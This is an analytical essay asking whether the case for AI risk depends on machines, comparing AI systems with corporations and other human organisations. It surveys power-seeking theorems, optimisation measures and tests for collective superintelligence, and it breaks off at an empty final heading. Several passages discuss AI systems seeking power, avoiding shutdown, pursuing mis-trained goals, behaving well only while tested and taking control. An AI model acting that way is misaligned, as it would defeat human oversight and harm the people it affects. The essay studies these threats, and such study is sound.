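# Does the case for AI risk depend on machines? Powerful optimisation by artificial minds and by human organisations

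## The argument for AI risk and the steps that depend on machines

According to the argument for AI risk, advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone or permanently end human control of the future, because very capable systems may pursue goals that people do not share. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, developed much of the argument in its present form, and well-known computer scientists such as Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton have since raised the same concern. Most versions involve computers, for example a program that thinks a thousand times faster than its makers, copies itself onto other machines and resists being switched off.

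The general argument for AI risk is that any process that steers the world far more powerfully than present ones, towards goals that are not ours, is dangerous whatever its substrate. A process's substrate is what it is made of or runs on, such as neurons, computer chips, or people following procedures. A machine-specific premise is a step in the case for AI risk that holds only for software minds, such as the premise that they are easy to copy.

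It matters whether the case for AI risk depends on machines, because people already live among large organisations with their own goals. If the general argument about powerful optimisation is sound, a powerful enough human organisation would be as dangerous as a machine, and the history of firms and states bears directly on AI. But if the case depends mainly on premises specific to machines, that history is a poor guide to AI, whether it seems reassuring or alarming.

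### The basic case

A critic wrote one of the clearest short statements of the argument. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, set down the case for existential risk as she had met it in countless conversations, and then listed the holes she saw in it. By "superhuman" she means somewhat more capable than the most capable human. The case has three premises:

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system is likely to be goal-directed.
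2. If the systems are goal-directed, the outcomes they aim at will probably be about as bad, by human lights, as an empty universe.
3. If most of them have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because the systems will be able to take control of it.

One reason to expect goal-directed systems is that they are worth money, since the owner can give the system an objective and leave the planning to it. Training may also produce them unintentionally, and a system with inconsistent preferences has some reason to make them consistent and so become more single-minded. The reasons for the second premise are that goals that are both harmless and useful look hard to find, while goals that are useful for a time and deadly later look easy to find ("maximise company revenue" is her example), and that nobody knows how to give a powerful system one specific goal. The systems could then gain control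 quickly, through runaway self-improvement or new technology, or slowly, as they accumulate resources.

Very little of this argument is specific to machines. Most of it still applies when Grace replaces "AI system" with "corporation", and she concludes that anyone making a sound argument has to say what makes AI different.

The first premise depends heavily on the term "goal-directed", which Grace thinks people use for different things. A utility maximiser always takes the action that best serves one fixed scoring of outcomes, given its beliefs. It has a reason to control anything that gives it leverage, which in the end means everything. But the calculation is intractable, so no physical system is a true maximiser. Real systems are what Grace calls pseudo-agents: they push towards some outcome without taking every opportunity to bring it about. She imagines a household robot built from a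 huge number of reflexes, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north", which reliably tidies the house but never looks for new ways to tidy. Buyers might well prefer such a robot, as employers often prefer staff who keep to the rules. Grace was writing in August 2022, when the best-known AI products turned a prompt into text or a picture. Companies have since put great effort into agents that plan and act, so the demand for goal-directedness is in less doubt than it was. How much goal-directedness is enough for disaster remains an open question, both for programs and for organisations such as ministries and banks.

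The second premise also depends on degree, in this case how misaligned a system is. A system is misaligned if its goals differ from those of the people it affects or the people who built it, and by that definition nearly everything is misaligned a little. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives the example of a system that slightly overvalues humans drinking green tea, which nobody needs to fear. The argument requires systems that care so little about human disempowerment that some other goal can outweigh it.

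On the third premise, Grace doubts that a single clever mind is the right unit of comparison. A genius in the stone age might struggle all day for a pot of water, while an average person in America today can order drinks from across the ocean, because the American has inherited shared discoveries and better ways of working together. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, the most celebrated mathematician of his day, among them. So to take control from humanity, a system would have to outdo societies, which is much harder than outdoing one person. But this also helps the general argument, because it implies that the most powerful steering on the planet already comes from large groups of people working together.

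### Measuring optimisation without mentioning minds

Comparing a program with a society requires a notion of power that does not assume a single thinker. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, supplied one by defining an optimisation process as anything, with or without a mind, that reliably pushes outcomes towards a small set of states ranked high by some criterion. His example is a Toyota Corolla. Almost none of the ways to arrange its atoms make a car, and most of those that do would suit a driver less well, so producing a Corolla means reaching one of a very small set of states out of an enormous number.

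Optimisation power is the smallness of that target. Count the possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved, divide by the number of all possible outcomes, and take the logarithm:

power in bits = −log₂ (outcomes ranked at least as high as the result ÷ all possible outcomes)

If only one in 1,024 possible outcomes is at least as good as the result, the result represents 10 bits of optimisation. One in a million is about 20 bits. Each additional bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good, and the bits of independent achievements add up.

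Yudkowsky holds that the idea of a powerful optimisation process is "necessary and sufficient" for discussing an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. In its simplest form, the general argument is that if a machine's outputs lead to human extinction, people die whether or not the machine is really intelligent. Yudkowsky also meant the term to cover more than single minds. When a reader remarked that a car-maker's success depends on the society around him, Yudkowsky replied that this was partly why he spoke of processes, since a nuclear power plant requires an economy and a history of science.

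The number of bits depends on how one counts the possible outcomes. Suppose a traveller finds a lost passport in a house with eight rooms and 128 drawers in each. The same search scores 3 bits if one counts rooms (one in eight) and 10 bits if one counts drawers (one in 1,024). In a second essay, *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) says that the count should reflect how likely each outcome would be without optimisation. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of rival proposals, builds this in as a default distribution, meaning what one expects to happen if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. For a chess program, random legal moves can serve as the default. For a trading company or an empire, choosing a default is close to guesswork, since nobody knows what would have happened without it. Yudkowsky concedes that exact figures are out of reach for most real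 problems. Nobody can therefore compare a given firm and a given AI system in bits, and the claim "far more powerful" has to rest on comparisons of performance at particular tasks.

Readers of the essays also objected that the measure ignores the time and other resources used. An exhaustive search, which tries every possibility, gets the top score however long it takes. Yudkowsky keeps the measure of power and defines intelligence separately as efficient optimisation, which is power divided by the resources used. Power alone seems the right starting point for judging danger, because a wasteful process with enormous resources can still do enormous harm, though waste may give others time to react.

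The measure also needs a ranking of outcomes, and someone can always invent one once the outcome is known. After any thirty coin flips, somebody could claim that a hidden mind wanted exactly the string that came up. To guard against this, Yudkowsky considers talk of a process's goals justified when it lets an observer predict results better than a plain description of the parts would. Groups of people can fail this test because their votes can produce circular preferences. If three partners rank plans A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, a majority will vote for A over B, for B over C and for C over A. Yudkowsky says that behaviour that follows such a cycle cannot be interpreted as optimisation at all.

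### Natural selection

Natural selection is the standard example of optimisation without a mind. Mutations occur by chance, but variants that leave more descendants become more common, and over a few billion years this filter has produced eyes, wings and immune systems. The process is extremely slow and wasteful. No engineer can yet build a butterfly, but human engineers use far less time and material than an ecosystem of millions of species, which is why Yudkowsky calls evolution stupid by human standards.

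Writers on AI risk take a second lesson from natural selection. It favoured genes that spread, but it produced humans, who mostly do not aim to spread their genes. They want food, sex, friends, status and many other things that accompanied reproduction in the ancestral environment, and when contraception became available they used it. A search that rewards one result can thus produce an agent that wants something else. Small experiments with trained AI systems show the same mismatch. Thorstad describes one in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent came to value the keys for themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

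The main objection is that training an AI system differs from natural selection in important ways. Selection works on genomes, which give only a rough outline of a brain that then learns for decades, whereas training adjusts the connections of the network itself. Selection has no foresight and no one checking the product, while developers choose the examples, test the result and train again when they dislike it. Contraception spread much faster than genes could respond, but a developer who notices a new situation can add it to the training data. Grace also suggests that a system that learns human values from examples might not leave out anything vital, since systems that learn human faces from photographs almost never leave off the nose.

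The objection weakens the inference a good deal but does not defeat it, because developers reward behaviour, and an agent with the wrong goal can behave well for as long as it is being tested. Natural selection shows that a mindless process can be a very strong optimiser and can produce organisms whose goals conflict with what it selected for. Only the study of AI training can settle how often it produces agents with such conflicting goals.

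### Goals and the pursuit of power

Two theses connect power with danger, and neither specifies what the optimiser is made of. The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named, holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Yudkowsky makes the same point about optimisation processes in general. The thesis implies that something can be good at getting results without wanting good things. These are easy to confuse because people use "good" both for what serves a purpose and for what is worth wanting. However, the thesis only concerns which goals are possible and does not establish which are likely.

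Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals give reasons for the same means, such as survival, resources and power. Grace illustrates how this leads to conflict. One person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but if each project might fail for lack of energy, the two people are rivals for it.

The best-known formal treatment is by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They work with Markov decision processes. Such a process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule giving the probability of each next state once the agent has acted. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy, which fixes what the agent does in each state, is optimal if it collects the most reward over time, with later rewards shrunk by a discount rate γ between 0 and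 1. Power is then the ability to achieve many different goals, and Turner and colleagues define it as an average over reward functions R:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the most reward an agent can expect to collect starting from state s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for starting there, which the agent can't control, and the factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit. If each state's reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1, a state where the agent can only stay put has power 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state where the agent can also move at once to a second state and stay there has power 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

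The central argument relies on symmetry. Suppose that going left opens some set of futures, and going right opens a copy of that set plus some extra futures. If left is best under a reward function, swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their counterparts on the right makes right best. So every reward function that favours left has a partner that favours right, while some that favour right still do after the swap. Right is therefore optimal for more reward functions than left, which is all that "tend to" means in the title. Shutdown or destruction is typically a dead end, and Turner and colleagues prove that in many environments with a dead end, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid it and keep options open.

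Those definitions don't refer to hardware. The states could be board positions, balance sheets or the map of a war, and the policy could belong to a program, a firm or a committee. But the proof requires a single reward function and behaviour that is optimal for it, so it doesn't cover a committee with cyclical preferences or an incoherent machine. A later chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones.

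Critics argue that the theorem does not establish the conclusion people draw from it. Thorstad separates three claims: that certain means would help to achieve a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents will in fact pursue those means, and that they will pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He accepts that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for AI risk needs the third claim, but the theorem is about which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

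In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objects to the theorems' claims about "most reward functions". The theorems assume almost nothing about designers, who will not choose a reward function at random. He also cites a result by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that, with so little assumed, agents converge only on preserving options, preserving their current goals and leaving less to chance. He adds that the modelled agents have no moral understanding, although existing language models reproduce a wide range of human moral judgements. Thorstad told GPT-4o, by his own account far from the best model, to cure cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right reasons. This is some evidence about what such a model understands, but weak evidence about what an agent will do in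 the middle of a long task when no one has asked it the moral question.

Tarsney (2025) concludes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the claim that power is useful for most goals is at least partly true, but may be of little use for predicting behaviour, because one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. It is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Grace makes a similar point with a personal example. Taking over the universe would in principle help her find romance, but it is so impractical that she never considers it. If it became easy enough, she might. On both accounts, the claim applies with full force only to agents with a realistic chance of total power, so the good behaviour of existing agents, human or artificial, who have no such chance, is weak evidence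 about how agents with one would behave.

### What holds only of software

Five machine-specific premises recur in the case for AI risk. The first four support Grace's third premise, that the systems will be able to take control, and the fifth supports Grace's second premise, that their goals will be bad.

Serial speed is how quickly a mind can complete steps of thought one after another. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while processors run through billions of cycles, but this ratio doesn't measure how much faster a machine would think, because one thought may take a great many cycles. If a machine thought a thousand times faster than a person, it would do nearly three years of continuous thinking in a day. A thousand people can also do a thousand days of thinking in a day, but none of them will have thought about anything for longer than a day, so they could not match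 the machine on a problem in which each step depends on the last.

Artificial minds are also easier to copy than the people in an organisation. A second copy of a program needs only the computer time to run it, and it starts with everything the first one had learned. A firm cannot duplicate a brilliant engineer, and raising and training a person takes two decades or more. Artificial minds and organisations differ just as sharply in internal bandwidth, the rate at which their parts exchange information. Programs can send each other whole files in an instant, while people have to put what they know into speech or writing, at a few words a second, and may be misunderstood.

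Because its code is editable, a program can re-engineer itself. Whether this changes anything fundamental was a main point of dispute in a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson's human test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team publicly demonstrated the first computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. If any group was going to improve itself into dominance, it was this one, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson argued that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, and he asked why a small team of AI minds should fare any better. Yudkowsky replied by pointing to "recursivity",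 the speed at which a competitor's output turns into new resources or a new structure for that competitor. Engelbart could improve his team's tools, but the brains using them stayed as they were. The episode is therefore good evidence that a human loop of improvement can stall, but little evidence about a loop that also revises the minds doing the work.

A different kind of premise is that training is opaque. Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding behaviour rather than writing in goals, and the resulting network, as Thorstad grants, remains difficult to interpret even after recent advances. This makes editable code less of an advantage, because although the numbers in a network are easy to change, hardly anyone can say what a given change will do. Human minds are opaque too, but people have long practice in reading one another and are familiar with the range of things humans want.

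All five are facts about software, and silicon matters only because it currently runs software fast. The clearest example is an emulated human brain, a computer model of one particular person's brain that is detailed enough to think as that person does. Nobody has built one, but Hanson and Carl Shulman both discussed the prospect in the 2008 debate. Such an emulation would be a human mind with human wants, and most of the list would apply to it.

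| Premise | Trained AI program | Emulated human brain | Organisation of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial speed | Yes | Yes, on fast enough hardware | No |
| Copying | Yes | Yes | No |
| Internal bandwidth | Yes | Within each mind, perhaps also between them | No, members talk and write |
| Editable code | Yes | Yes, if anyone knows what to edit | The rules, but not the members |
| Goals from opaque training | Yes | No, the goals are those of the person scanned | No, members' goals are human |

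An emulation of a decent person might be safe because it would have that person's mind, while a thousand fast copies of a ruthless person could be dangerous even if none of them had alien goals. Conversely, people working through a program's instructions with pencil and paper would be running software, but without a computer's speed.

### People as machine parts

The general argument is older than the field of AI safety. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made it in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a popular book on the subject published in 1950 and revised in 1954. He warned readers against handing decisions to machines that take every instruction literally, and added that he did not mean only machines of metal. When an organisation uses people as "cogs and levers and rods", and not as responsible human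 beings, he wrote, "it matters little that their raw material is flesh and blood". He named bureaus, vast laboratories, armies and corporations as examples. He illustrated the danger with the story of the monkey's paw, in which a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death at the factory.

Wiener feared that people would hand over their decisions without first asking what they wanted. He did not claim that such organisations are vastly more capable than people, or that they would seize the world. But his remark bears on Thorstad's bank robbery example. Thorstad stays honest because one person, with all his scruples, makes the whole choice. An organisation that divides the choice, so that one clerk checks a form and another releases a payment, may leave nobody with a decision to which their scruples apply. Whether real organisations get that far is an empirical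 question, and their members, unlike cogs, can refuse, leak and resign.

People who disagree about AI and corporations are often answering different questions. The first is whether a process that steers the world far more powerfully than anything does today, towards goals unlike ours, would be dangerous if it were made of people. Orthogonality and the power-seeking theorems bear on this question, and whether they apply does not depend on what the process is made of. The second is whether people could form such a process at all, given that they think at a fixed speed, cannot be copied and have to communicate in words. Someone can consistently answer yes to the first question and no to the second, and would then hold that the general argument is correct but that only machines are ever likely to meet its conditions. Settling the second question requires more than argument; it requires evidence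 about what groups of people achieve compared with what their best members could have done alone.

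## What would show that people can form a far more powerful optimiser

Bostrom calls this kind of group a collective superintelligence. The EA Forum encyclopedia entry *Collective superintelligence* takes the definition from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*: a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". His baseline is the early twenty-first century, and he allows that present-day humanity might come close to superintelligence by the standards of the last ice age. Current cognitive systems include today's firms, governments and scientific fields, so no existing organisation can qualify, and evidence from existing groups is always indirect. It can show only whether they behave as one would expect if a far more capable group were possible.

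Bostrom distinguishes two other forms. A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster (EA Forum, *Speed superintelligence*). A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent" (EA Forum, *Quality superintelligence*). *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, explains this last form by comparing humans with other animals, which could not do our intellectual work however long they had. Bostrom thinks each form could eventually bring about the others, for example if a large research community invented a fast artificial mind. But that would only show that people can build a powerful optimiser out of machines, and this section is about what a group can do directly.

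A collective superintelligence need not be wise. Pollock's notes on *Superintelligence* quote Bostrom's imagined example of an organisation of very well coordinated knowledge workers. It can run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology, yet it neglects existential risks and collapses after a short burst of growth. So foolish decisions by governments are not enough to show that people can't form a very powerful optimiser.

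### What makes evidence strong

A result is strong evidence for a claim if it is much more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second, and it multiplies the odds:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone gives a 5% chance to the claim that people can form an optimiser far more powerful than any present one. Some group then achieves a result that had a probability of 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 8, so the original odds of 1 to 19 become 8 to 19, a probability of about 30%. The 0.8 and 0.1 are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

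A well-designed airliner is only weak evidence that people can form a far more powerful optimiser, though it may seem just as impressive because no single engineer could design one. Almost everybody expects a firm with thousands of engineers and a large budget to design good airliners, whether or not people can form such an optimiser. If the probability of good airliners is 0.99 if they can and 0.97 if they can't, the ratio is about 1.02, and a 5% probability that they can rises to 5.1%.

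If somebody makes a serious attempt and the first result doesn't appear, the ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.9, and the 5% falls to about 1%. Two successes with a ratio of 8 each would raise the 5% to 77% if they were independent, but two successes by one organisation rarely are, because the same talented founder or rich sponsor may explain both.

A good test is therefore one that groups would probably fail if they were no more than many people working side by side. Six tests meet this condition to different degrees:

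1. The group does better than its best member working alone.
2. It succeeds on serial tasks, in which each step must wait for the one before.
3. It succeeds in many unrelated domains.
4. Its results keep improving as it grows.
5. It improves its own method of working, and the improvements speed up later ones.
6. It gets results that no member could have found, or even recognised as right, alone.

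### Beating the best member

*When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*, a study of group decision rules, uses psychologists' distinction between weak synergy, where a group outperforms its average member, and strong synergy, where it outperforms its best member. Weak synergy is poor evidence that people can form a far more powerful optimiser, because a group can achieve it just by listening to whoever knows most. Strong synergy, the best-member standard, requires the members to produce something together that none of them had at the start. The study notes that groups often fall short of strong synergy, and *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) found the same shortfall in teams of AI agents.

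A group can do much better than individuals just by having more chances. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* (2016), a survey by a research group that studies the future of AI, describes a 1932 experiment by Shaw in which groups of four solved reasoning problems much more often than individuals did. If each person has a 30% chance of solving a problem, and a group succeeds whenever any member does, then a group of four succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, without any collaboration beyond accepting the right answer. But the members of Shaw's groups also corrected one another's errors. On the two problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and someone other than the proposer had rejected them.

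A fairer comparison is between a group and the best of an equal number of people working separately. *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006) made this comparison using a puzzle in which ten letters stood for ten numbers. On each trial, participants proposed an equation in letters, received the answer in letters, and then guessed at part of the code. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of the same number of individuals. Strong synergy is therefore real, at least where a right answer is easy to confirm. But since small groups already achieve it at puzzles, a narrow win of this kind is likely whether or not people can form a vastly more powerful group. Stronger evidence would need a larger margin and a harder task.

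Two of Yudkowsky's terms provide a stricter standard. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to an observer if the observer can't predict in which direction its estimates will be wrong. It is instrumentally efficient relative to an observer if its strategy always serves its goals at least as well as any strategy the observer can think of. The prices of heavily traded shares come close to epistemic efficiency relative to most investors, who can't reliably predict large short-term changes from public information. A modern chess program is instrumentally efficient relative to an ordinary player, so if it makes a strange move, the player should conclude that the move is good.

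Firms do not meet this standard. A commenter on the AI Impacts article points out that a company's share price often rises when it dismisses its chief executive or abandons a mistake that outsiders had recognised for years. Markets combine many people's forecasts, but nobody has a comparable way to combine their strategic judgement. No amount of money, for example, would reliably buy the best nuclear plant design that humans could imagine. The commenter concludes that corporations are not superintelligences. Someone replied that efficiency is relative, and that a company might still be efficient relative to the people who try to control it.

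The comment is good evidence that firms often fail the best-member standard in strategy, since an employee who sees a better plan has outdone the firm on that question. It is weaker evidence about how dangerous organisations are, because the employee lacks the firm's factories and money, and an organisation can do a great deal of harm while making mistakes that everybody can see.

### Serial tasks

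Latency is the time one task takes from start to finish, and throughput is the number of tasks finished in a given time. Ten therapists have ten times the throughput of one because they can see ten times as many patients, but no patient's session ends sooner. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold would have the answer in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching at once would find it only slightly sooner than one.

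A parallel task splits into parts that people can do at the same time, so more workers reduce its latency as well. Most real work is a mixture. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, pointed out in 1967 what follows for machines with many processors, and the same arithmetic applies to people. If s is the share of the work that must be done in sequence and N is the number of workers, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)

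If 5% of the work is serial, ten workers are about 7 times as fast as one, a hundred about 17 times and a thousand about 19.6 times. No number of workers gives more than a 20-fold speed-up. A project that would take one person twenty years contains a year of serial work, so it will take at least a year however many people join. Amdahl's law also assumes that communication takes no time, which is far from true for people. Unlike extra workers, a faster mind shortens the serial part as well as the rest.

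Organisations partly escape the limit by thinking in advance. If someone steals chewing gum from a branch of the American retail chain Target, an employee can react about as fast as any person could. The company did its thinking months or years earlier, when it decided where to station employees and what they should do. *Superintelligence 5* observes that it adds no new problem-solving at the moment of the theft. Planning ahead works for situations that somebody foresaw, but much less well against an opponent who keeps creating new ones.

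The law also assumes that the method is fixed. A group might turn a serial task into a parallel one, for example by having different people explore every plausible next step at once, so that the right continuation is ready when needed. Or it might make fewer wrong turns than an individual would. If groups could only add up their members' efforts, it would be surprising for a group to beat its best member in the same time on a task that really is serial. Such a task is therefore a good test of whether groups can do more than that. Chess is the obvious choice, since each move depends on the one before, and crowds have played it against grandmasters.

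### Breadth and size

An organisation's success in one field can usually be explained by tools and knowledge specific to that field. An aircraft maker has wind tunnels, decades of records and procedures adopted after earlier crashes, none of which would help it write a treaty or prove a theorem. If one organisation did very well at all three, its success would be harder to explain without some general ability to combine minds.

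An organisation can look broad simply because it employs many specialists. A hospital treats many more kinds of illness than any one doctor could, though each patient may get no better care than the relevant specialist would give alone. Breadth is good evidence of a more powerful optimiser only if the group beats its best member in each domain, or handles problems for which it had hired nobody. There is some evidence that groups have a general ability. According to AI Impacts, Woolley and colleagues found in 2010 that groups that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on others, and that this depended more on how well members coordinated than on their average or highest intelligence. But this correlation between tasks would appear even if every group performed modestly.

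Size matters because adding people is the most obvious way to make a group far more powerful. The simplest ways of combining people give diminishing returns. If people only make independent random proposals and choose the best, doubling the number of proposals adds about one bit of optimisation power, so eight billion people with one proposal each would reach only about 33 bits. If they average independent estimates, the typical error shrinks with the square root of their number, so a hundred people cut it to a tenth of one person's error. Averaging does not remove any error they all share.

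When a group decides by majority vote, adding members can even make it less accurate. If each voter independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority in a group of three is right 65% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%. On a misleading question, where each voter has only a 40% chance, the figures are 35% and 2%. A large crowd therefore gets nearly all the easy questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, while a small committee gets some of the misleading ones right. Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos argue that real expert groups face a mix of easy and misleading questions, and that smaller crowds can then outperform larger ones (abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *What is optimal group size for solving hard problems?*, 2018).

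The experiments point the same way. In the code-breaking study, groups of four and five did no better than groups of three, so a group can clearly beat its best member and still stop improving after only a few people. *The more the merrier*, which pooled the answers of people working separately, suggests that large groups may be a poor choice for complex problems whose right answer is hard to prove to others. But according to *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on work and automation, a 2021 study by Almaatouq and colleagues found that teams almost always beat the best individual once tasks become complex. The answers to complex tasks may or may not be easy to prove, so the two findings can both be right. Neither comes from groups nearly as large as a collective superintelligence would presumably be.

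The historical evidence involves larger numbers but no controlled comparison. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one reader reported from his own counts that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, so the total number of significant advances hardly depended on how many scientists there were. Others replied that the easy discoveries had already been made. A physicist said the first experiments on graphene, a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon, were fairly simple, but a few years later he had to stack several such layers without a flaw to get a publishable result. He also doubted that science would keep up its present pace if it were cut back to its size in the 1700s. The counts can't show whether the decline came from worse organisation or harder problems. A proper test would give groups of different sizes the same problem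 at the same time.

### Improving the method and outrunning the members

The fifth test requires a group to change how it reasons or divides its work, and then to use the gain to find the next change faster. Buying better software doesn't count, because that improvement comes from outside. Engelbart's team attempted something like this and stalled. Over the long run, people have managed it. *SRG 4*, another guide from the same reading group, lists writing and printing among the innovations that made human organisations smarter, but these took centuries to spread.

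In another passage that Pollock quotes, Bostrom says that the enormous effort people put into better networks and organisations raises humanity's total capacity by perhaps a couple of percent a year. At 2% a year, capacity doubles in 35 years and grows a hundredfold in about 230. Bostrom also says that organisations need constant reform just to avoid getting worse, and that those run by humans work on human timescales, so even a sudden jump in the rate of reform would not produce a fast takeoff. Steady growth at this pace is likely whether or not a far more powerful group is possible. Growth that kept accelerating because of the group's own reforms would be much stronger evidence that one is possible.

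The sixth test concerns what a group's members can understand. If one member can recognise a good answer, the group may just be a large search with that member as judge, and it can't reliably choose answers whose merits the judge fails to see. Bostrom thinks a loosely integrated collective can't solve some problems for a related reason. These problems have many interdependent parts and no steps that people can check separately, so nobody can solve them piecemeal. He suggests that some problems in strategy, art and science may be like this.

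A result that its audience couldn't recognise in advance is an example of what Yudkowsky calls strong uncontainability. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of someone from the tenth century who wonders how people in the twentieth cool their houses. He might think of diverting a stream through the living room, but he wouldn't expect an air conditioner to work even if he saw its exact blueprint, because he doesn't know how pressure relates to temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes the general case as winning with options that observers did not imagine, could not invent and would not understand from a glimpse.

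The people of both centuries had the same kind of brain, so accumulated human knowledge can produce results that outsiders would not recognise. The sixth test is harder to pass because it concerns the organisation's own members. Refrigeration engineers understand air conditioners, as did the people who developed them. An organisation would pass if it regularly reached correct answers that none of its own people could have judged correct, even with the whole answer in front of them, and that only later events confirmed. Nothing can pass in a simple, fully understood domain such as noughts and crosses, so failure there is not evidence against organisations.

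### The questions AI Impacts asked

In 2016, AI Impacts proposed studying organisations as existing cases of superhuman intelligence. It asked whether any of them have the characteristics that some researchers expect to cause a catastrophic intelligence explosion and, if none do, how they differ from future AI. It also asked whether controlling an institution resembles giving an AI the right values, and whether control works only by making a group less capable. Other questions were which tasks large organisations do much better than a person, and for which tasks there is a limit to how much better they could ever be.

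As a tentative answer to part of this, the article reported that most of the experiments it had found, on tasks from mazes to crosswords, showed groups outperforming individuals. But much of that evidence concerns weak synergy or the advantage of having more chances. AI Impacts also listed reasons why organisations may be a limited guide to AI. A fence can hold people but not software, and designers who work with people have fewer options because they cannot separate a person's mental modules and recombine them.

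A later answer, AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*, calls corporations superintelligent only in a limited sense. They can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, because this work divides into pieces one person can handle. But no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have invented general relativity in Einstein's place. The first limit follows from latency. The second is a thought experiment, and how convincing it is depends on how one imagines the physicists working together.

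One reader objected that many minds working in parallel are different from many minds whose work somebody has organised, and that sufficiently clever organisation might make ordinary people emulate the mind of a greater intelligence. Bostrom's claim about unsolvable problems covers only loosely integrated groups. So if a corporation fails the six tests, that is evidence only about the ways firms have organised people so far, and a more tightly integrated group might still pass.

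## The business corporation

People who compare AI with an existing organisation usually choose the business corporation. It has a goal that is easy to state, it can do things that no individual can, and it sometimes does harm that few of its staff would choose to do on their own. Some writers conclude that misaligned superintelligence is already here. Others find the comparison reassuring, because people have survived centuries of living with corporations.

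### Companies as machines for profit

In *Dude you broke the Future*, a talk at a hackers' congress in Leipzig, the science-fiction writer Stross (2017) described corporations as "slow AIs". As Boing Boing (2017) reported the talk, they show what happens when people build "machines" that optimise for one kind of growth above every moral consideration. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short notice of the talk, adds that Stross wants economists and technologists to use the history of companies as a template for thinking about AI. Mishra (2025), in *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers*, connects the analogy with a well-known thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns everything within reach into them, including people. Stuart Russell has similarly described the fossil-fuel industry as a profit-maximiser that outmanoeuvred the rest of humanity over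 climate change.

Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* suggests that the pursuit of profit served people for a long time but has stopped doing so. For generations, firms made the most money by inventing things and improving their customers' lives, so profit stayed close to human welfare without being the same thing. Once firms have enough influence, they may make more by reshaping politics and the planet to suit themselves. Some writers fear that an AI system could likewise behave well until it has the power to do otherwise. The essay presents its argument as hasty speculation with "about a million caveats" and offers no measurements. Supporting it would require evidence that firms earn a growing share of their profit from influence rather than from better products.

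In *On the existential risks of artificial intelligence*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette calls large multinational companies "profit robots" and argues that they are already largely autonomous from the human community. Other institutions own most of their shares, their international reach makes them less subject to any one state's laws, and they spend heavily on advertising and lobbying. By his figure, individuals directly own only 6% of the oil company Shell, which was preparing to drill in the Arctic as global warming melted the ice. Brette thinks it might be "a bit dramatic" to call such companies an existential risk, but he considers the danger from them real and the danger from autonomous AI a distraction.

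Brette concludes more from the ownership figures than they support. A pension fund is an institution, but it holds shares on behalf of people, who could in principle tell it how to vote. He also describes Volkswagen as a company that humans don't own, which is odd because the Porsche and Piëch families control most of its votes through a holding company. The figures do support a weaker claim, that the people who benefit from a company's profits often have little part in its decisions and know little about them.

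### Chiang's argument and the replies to it

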